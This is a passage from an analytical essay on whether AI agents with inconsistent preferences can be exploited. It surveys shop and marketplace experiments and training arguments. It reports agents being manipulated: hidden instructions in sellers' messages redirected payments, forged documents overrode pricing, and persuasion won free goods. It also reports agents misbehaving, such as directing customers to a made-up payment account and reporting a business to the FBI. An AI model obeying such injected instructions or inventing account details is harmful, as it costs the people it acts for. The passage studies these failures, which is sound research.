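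Ford and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Paleka and colleagues also asked every question in a separate session. Their results therefore describe a company whose many copies of a model deal with the public separately better than they describe one agent that keeps a record of its trades. Someone using Goldstein's money pump would look for the separate copies. Goldstein suggests that people might one day use such pumps to take resources away from rogue AI systems, and that short conversations might be safer for this reason. A rogue system could defeat this plan by keeping notes.

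Even thorough questioning may not reveal how a model will trade. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 different characters to play, measured their preferences with 15 standard tests, then had them play three games in which personal gain conflicts with the good of the group. The test results didn't consistently predict how the models played, though their play in one game helped predict their play in the others. Someone who wants to exploit an agent would learn more from watching it trade than from giving it a questionnaire.

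### Two shops with a persuadable manager

The best-known trading agent ran a shop. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. Almost all the customers worked for Anthropic. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800, and Anthropic's account, *Project Vend* (2025), explains how:

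- Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold a large batch for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall.
- For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account that it had made up.
- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius said that it would keep the request in mind, and so missed a profit of up to $85.

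One episode looks like inconsistent preferences, but a shopkeeper with consistent preferences who was easy to persuade would also have given the discounts. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius announced that it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days, like a consumer who always plans to start her diet tomorrow. Nobody led Claudius through a series of trades, though. Customers asked for discounts and got them.

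In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius had newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But the manager was no tougher than Claudius, and granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

The Wall Street Journal ran a similar shop in its newsroom, described in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (2025). Journalists persuaded the agent to make everything free. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave them away. When a second agent restored the prices, a reporter produced forged documents that seemed to show the company's board had overruled it, and the prices went back to zero. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

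### Simulated businesses and real markets

Andon Labs also built a simulated version, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson describe in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, orders stock by e-mail and sets the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with more than $2,200 on average, but its results varied widely. Agents failed when they forgot orders or thought goods had arrived before they had. One decided the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a crime. A later version adds suppliers who overcharge or change the terms of a deal, so an agent can also lose money by believing them.

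In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a larger simulation by Microsoft researchers, 100 agents searched for businesses, asked for offers and paid for meals or home repairs on behalf of customers, while 300 agents sold them for businesses. The buying agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. The researchers also had some businesses lie about their reputation or hide instructions in their messages. Some models resisted, but GPT-4o and two smaller models could be led to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses.

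Taking the first offer is inconsistent because the agent would choose differently if the same two restaurant offers arrived in the opposite order. A coherent agent might still do this if looking further took a lot of time or effort, but reading a second message takes an AI agent almost none. When the first offer is worse, the customer loses the difference in a single trade, and the faster seller gains without knowing the agent's preferences or making another offer.

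Agents have also traded in real financial markets. In a 2025 contest called *Alpha Arena*, the company Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. Two models made money and four lost money, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each lost more than half of their stake. Gemini made more than 200 trades and paid over $1,000 in fees.

An agent that buys a coin, sells it and buys it again pays a fee on each trade, but this doesn't show that its preferences are inconsistent. Prices and the agent's forecasts changed between trades, and someone with coherent preferences who kept revising their forecasts would trade the same way. Most of Gemini's loss also came from bets that went wrong rather than from fees.

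| Case | Who made the offers | Loss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop | Employees | Discounts and free goods | Persuasion |
| Anthropic's shop | Employees | Metal cubes sold below cost, made-up payment account | Errors of arithmetic and memory |
| Newspaper's shop | Journalists | More than $1,000 | Persuasion and false documents |
| Vending-Bench | Simulated suppliers and customers | Stock and sales | Errors of memory |
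| Magentic Marketplace | Simulated businesses | Better offers | Taking the first offer |
| Magentic Marketplace | Dishonest simulated businesses | Whole payments | False information and hidden instructions |
| Alpha Arena | Cryptocurrency market | Up to more than half of $10,000 | Bad forecasts, plus fees |

Nobody documented a loss from a cycle of trades in any of these cases, and the published accounts don't describe anyone trying to cause one. The researchers who measured inconsistency calculated what a dealer could earn, but didn't trade with the models.

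### How many offers the agents met

The number of offers varied widely. A buying agent in *Magentic Marketplace* might hear from a few businesses before it paid for one meal. A *Vending-Bench* agent could send up to 2,000 messages in a run, many of them about stock or prices. The models in *Alpha Arena* reconsidered their positions every few minutes, so they had thousands of chances to trade.

Few of these offers could have been part of a money pump, which works only if the agent can get back to where it started. Shops don't usually take back crisps they have sold, and customers can't return a meal they have eaten. Only the cryptocurrency traders could move freely in and out of the same goods, but market prices weren't based on any one model's preferences.

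Counterparties had the most control in the two office shops. The customers knew they were dealing with a language model, could message it as often as they liked, and enjoyed finding its weaknesses. But they had little reason to look for a cycle. The journalists got a PlayStation 5, which costs about $500, by asking for it, and a customer who made 10 cents a swap would need 5,000 swaps to earn as much. This supports the philosophers' point that a counterparty with an easier method won't bother with a money pump. It also means these shops provide little evidence of how well a cycle would have worked.

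Taking the first offer is a more expensive inconsistency. Suppose a company's model shops for a million people, each of whom makes 50 purchases a year, and this habit costs them an average of 10 cents a purchase. Together they lose $5 million a year, and they may notice that a rival's agent gets better prices. The company could fix this by having the agent wait for several offers and compare them in more than one order. That would cost far less than $5 million and wouldn't change any circular preferences the model has about jokes or hotel rooms.

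## Whether training removes inconsistency

Inconsistency can lower an agent's scores in training, before the agent meets a customer or a rival, because developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*. The agent attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. One attempt is an *episode*, and its score is the *reward*.

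Suppose a company trains an agent to furnish offices, and takes 1 point off the reward for every $100 the agent spends. The agent prefers desk B to desk A, C to B, and A to C, and the shop charges $10 for each exchange. In some episodes the agent buys A, exchanges it for B, then C, then A again, and pays $30 in fees. In others it buys A and happens to keep it, and scores 0.3 points more. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to keep the desk. This can happen without anyone knowing the agent's preferences or arranging the offers, as long as the shop accepts exchanges.

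Training can remove the inconsistency only if the reward counts the loss and the training includes a shop that accepts exchanges. If customers rate the finished office out of 10 and never see the bill, the exchange fees don't lower the agent's reward, and the habit can survive.

The agent could also regain its points without becoming coherent. It could learn never to return a desk while its preferences stayed circular. A dealer who came to the office and offered swaps might still be able to exploit it.

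### How often the situation has to come up

A rare loss is hard to detect because scores vary for many other reasons. In a made-up example, an inconsistency lowers the score by 0.1 points whenever a certain situation arises, and episode scores have a standard deviation of 1. The developer knows the average score of a consistent version of the agent and wants to find out whether the inconsistent version does worse.

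If the episodes are independent, the average score over *N* of them has a typical random error of 1/√*N*. The loss is as large as this error when *N* equals 1 divided by the square of the average loss per episode:

- If the situation arises in every episode, the average loss is 0.1, so *N* = 1/0.1² = 100.
- If it arises in 1 of 100 episodes, the average loss is only 0.001, so *N* = 1/0.001² = 1,000,000.
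- If the developer can trace the loss to the situation, only the episodes where it arises matter. The developer needs 100 of those, which takes about 10,000 episodes in total.

Suppose a situation arises in a share *p* of episodes and the agent loses *l* points each time. Comparing average scores takes about 1/(*p* × *l*)² episodes, and tracing the loss takes about 1/(*p* × *l*²). If the situation arises once in 10,000 episodes and the agent loses 0.1 points each time, the first takes about 10 billion episodes and the second about 1 million.

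These figures are rough. With 100 episodes in the first case, the inconsistent version will look worse about 84% of the time, and raising this to 98% takes four times as many episodes. If the developer also has to estimate the consistent version's score, they need twice as many episodes of each version. But the developer could cancel out much of the variation by giving both versions the same offices and shops. If this cut the standard deviation to 0.1, every episode count would fall by a factor of 100.

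Reinforcement learning also usually adjusts the agent in many small steps, before any result is clear. On average, these steps go in the right direction even when the loss is too small to detect. But random variation also changes the agent, so a weak average effect can take a very long time to add up.

Tracing a loss to its cause is easy when the receipts show three exchange fees, but harder when the agent chooses the wrong desk early on and runs out of money for chairs fifty steps later.

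If a fault causes a loss only in a situation that never arises in training, no number of episodes will reveal the loss. A developer who suspects a particular fault can make the situation that triggers it arise in every episode, which brings the number of episodes needed back to about 100, but this works only for faults that someone has thought of.

### The case for strong pressure

Training is only one part of making AI systems capable. Engineers look for failures and correct them. Companies keep and build on their most capable systems and abandon the others. AI systems also help to develop their successors, for example by generating training data or finding better training methods. If inconsistency makes a system less competent, these efforts should tend to reduce it. Yudkowsky has given a 75% probability that strong, general pressure of this kind will have shaped any agent powerful enough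 to matter to humanity's survival.

His article on Arbital doesn't predict that agents will be perfectly coherent, because perfect coherence would take too much computation. He considers an agent judging whether a mathematical statement A is true, when another statement B would be very helpful in proving it. Asked about A alone, the agent might say 40%. Asked whether A and B are both true, it might notice that B helps prove A and say 60%, although the probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability that A is. An observer could catch this inconsistency, but the agent never holds both opinions at once. The agent would often lose more by checking every related statement before answering than by making the mistake.

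The argument is strongest for losses that happen often and are easy to trace, like Yudkowsky's $150 of circular taxi rides. He makes an exception for faults that training fails to remove, which could plausibly include a fault that only shows up in average scores after 10 billion episodes. But such a fault can last only if the agent also fails to find it or doesn't bother to fix it, and a very capable agent may be better than its training process at tracing rare losses.

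### What it costs to become consistent

Philosophers who doubt the forecast about AI argue that the cost of removing every inconsistency, the *c* in *n* × *l* > *c*, is larger than it looks, partly because it includes the other improvements the developer could have made with the same effort. Suppose the furnishing agent also misreads floor plans and loses an average of 0.05 points per episode as a result. The developer can detect this fault in about 400 episodes, and fixing it gains 50 times as much as fixing the inconsistency that loses 0.1 points in 1 of 100 episodes. A developer with a limited budget will work on the floor plans. If training became cheap enough to fix everything, this part of the cost would disappear.

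Consistency also takes computing power. An agent that maximises expected utility exactly has to take account of every way the world might be. If 60 yes-or-no facts matter to a decision, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would take about 37 years to check them all. An agent that only acts *as if* it had done the calculation still needs some way to arrive at the right answer.

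An agent with a detailed picture of the world can't be perfectly coherent, but it can come close with less computation by ignoring most of the facts, using shortcuts that usually give the right answer, or being careful only in the situations it meets most often.

The last drawback of removing inconsistency arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that consistently ranks A first, B second and C third. If the successor holds C, it will pay to swap it for A. Its maker prefers C to A, so by the maker's preferences the successor has paid for a worse outcome. The same problem arises whichever of the three preferences the successor reverses. If few dealers will ever offer all three swaps, the maker may do better to pass on its circular preferences.

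This assumes that the maker cares about what happens, not who chooses it. It also matters much less for human developers. A company that removes its agent's circular preferences among desks gives up nothing it wanted, unless those preferences came from its customers.

These philosophers conclude that the drawbacks of *full* immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. They also accept that the effort put into AI systems will push them towards behaving like expected utility maximisers, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. They seem right to me about the direction of this push, but we can't tell from the drawbacks how far it will go.

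### Whether an agent would reform itself

An agent might also change its own preferences, without waiting for a developer. Katja Grace sets out what this would take in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021):

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of the loss motivates it to become coherent.
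- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition may fail because an inconsistent agent may not regard the loss as a loss. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly $1 or exactly $2, depending on how the question is asked. If it buys an apple for $2 and sells it for $1, it has lost a dollar, but it considered both trades fair, so by its own standards it should be no worse off.

The inconsistency spreads to other goods. If the agent values an apple at both $1 and $2, and a loaf of bread at $2, then a loaf is worth two apples at the first price and one at the second, so one apple is as good as two. By continuing this reasoning, the agent could conclude that almost everything is worth the same. It would then have no more reason to become consistent than to become less consistent.

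Grace isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform "by its own lights", but guesses that in practice such creatures often do. The agent with the apples presumably also prefers a dollar to nothing. This preference conflicts with the conclusion it reached through the two trades, so it has to trust one or the other. Most people would trust the simple preference and decide that their prices were wrong. A machine might do the same, but its preferences don't force it to.

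Training avoids this puzzle because the reward already settles that a lost dollar is a loss. The developer doesn't need the agent to agree.

Grace also expects an agent that reforms to end up much like it was before, but less conflicted. If it sometimes treats a red ball as worth 10 blue balls and sometimes as worth 15, it might settle on 12. An agent that always values red balls at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days isn't inconsistent, so it doesn't have that reason to change. Its owner might still want to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have spent $2 more than they needed to.

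### Whether larger models are more consistent

If training for general capability also made models coherent, more capable models should be more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then compared the consistency of each model's choices with its score on a test of general knowledge.

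Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of them. A model that chose by coin flip would have circular preferences in 25%. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

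A rate of circular preferences below 1% can still leave many circles. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so even if preferences ran in a circle in only 1 in 1,000 sets, a counterparty who searched the list could find over 20,000 of them.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a formula to each model's choices, giving every outcome an average value plus some random variation. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. No formula of this kind explains the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found, but it can still predict most choices well.

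Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply more directly in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, the versions might range from a charity vaccinating 100 children to one vaccinating 10,000. They had models compare each version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers vaccinating 1,000 children to a new museum, it should also prefer vaccinating 2,000 to the museum. If it instead chooses the museum over vaccinating 2,000, its preferences are circular, because it prefers vaccinating 2,000 to vaccinating 1,000 when it compares them directly.

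Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 of these lists, which gave each model 3,000 series of seven comparisons. A model passed a series if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it. The table shows the share of series that some of the models passed, with and without *reasoning* (working through a question at length before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
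|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one both times. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models more than size did, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

However, a model can pass the test by ignoring the numbers. One that always chooses the museum, no matter how many children the charity vaccinates, passes every series. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices barely changed as the outcomes improved, so it may have passed some series this way. The test also counts a tiny dip in a model's probability of choosing an outcome as a failure, even if its usual choice stays the same. But Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were nearly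 unanimous, so many of the failures are probably real reversals.

Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions. It isn't clear that this second stage makes a model more consistent. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the series, against 79.5% for the finished model. But Ajayi and colleagues read the base model's probabilities directly instead of counting its choices over 20 trials. Probabilities almost never stay exactly the same between versions, so this method detects small dips that counting would miss.

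*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) found the opposite pattern in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Most versions satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from those trained to chat or follow instructions.

Some good results may only show that a model can follow an instruction. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested four conditions for expected utility, but told the models to maximise money in the tests of continuity and independence. These results are still useful, because a shopping agent could receive the same instruction, but they don't show what the models would choose without it.

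A model that answers surveys consistently may still not act on the preferences it reports. Zhou (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had said they strongly preferred, in return for good work. The models did no better than when they were offered an outcome they disliked, or nothing at all. This could have happened because they were already doing their best or didn't believe the offer, but it is still a reason not to assume a model will trade according to its reported preferences.

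### A different kind of incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that models' mistakes become more "incoherent" the longer the models work on a task. This *error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from random variation between attempts, rather than from getting the same thing wrong each time. The paper did not measure inconsistent preferences.

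Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 8. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the error-incoherence is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. This measure wouldn't detect circular preferences in a model whose answers never varied.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, it was higher in the longer ones. Larger versions of the Qwen3 model had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

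A dealer can still exploit an agent whose choices vary randomly from one offer to the next by leading it back and forth. Random variation can also make training less effective. In the illustration with the desks, the number of episodes needed to reveal a loss grows with the square of the standard deviation of scores. If long tasks doubled that standard deviation, it would take 400 episodes instead of 100 to reveal the same loss.

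Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent can do this before it buys a desk, but it can't average over repeated purchases.

### Training for consistency directly

Developers can penalise inconsistency before it lowers a score. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes generating large numbers of questions about probabilities and purchases, and penalising a model when its answers contradict each other. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure profit that a bookmaker could make per dollar of tickets. Suppose an agent pays 52 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. It would pay 51 cents for half of each and be certain to get back 50 cents, so the penalty is 1 cent.

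Andrews penalizes inconsistent purchases using Afriat's measure, which is how far the budgets must shrink before the inconsistency disappears. The shopper with the apples and pears would get a penalty of 0.2. The amount a trader could extract is a more natural measure of the damage, but it can jump when the purchases change slightly, which Andrews considers a drawback for training.

This method removes much of the sampling problem. The developer can write every set of questions so that the answers could contradict each other, and can calculate the penalty from the answers without waiting to see whether it rains. But the penalty is zero for a model that always gives rain a 1% chance and no rain 99%, however often it rains. Andrews presents the method as an addition to other training, and hasn't tested it.

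Training for accuracy can also make forecasts more consistent. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for predicting events correctly. Its forecasts then failed fewer of the consistency checks devised by Paleka and colleagues, although nobody had trained it on those checks.

Training that penalizes squared error should push a forecaster toward consistency. The trader who moved forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite to 45% and 55% made a sure profit, and the same change lowers the total squared error of the two forecasts, from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. The gain is only 0.005, so most of the pressure on the forecaster is to be right about the event.

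What matters for the forecast about AI is whether consistency learned in one place, such as a financial market, spreads to others. People who had lost to a money pump became more consistent in other choices too, but the evidence on models is thinner:

- Paleka and colleagues' repair of one kind of contradiction didn't reliably help with other kinds.
- Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that updates its probabilities correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks, according to Andrews.
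- Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. This reduced its political bias, including in situations that weren't part of the training. But they were changing what the model preferred, and didn't set out to make it more consistent.

None of the training studies that Andrews describes ran a money pump on a model and then tested its choices in other areas. An experiment like the ones on people would be easy to design. Researchers could take money from a model whenever it traded in a circle among hotel rooms, train it on the results, and then check for circular choices among jobs or charities.

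A model's consistency can also depend on the role it is given. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which telling a model to act as an expert in a field such as biotechnology made its purchases substantially less consistent. A developer who trained an agent to shop consistently would therefore need a separate test to know whether it also invests consistently, and would have reason to pay for one only if they expected the agent to invest.
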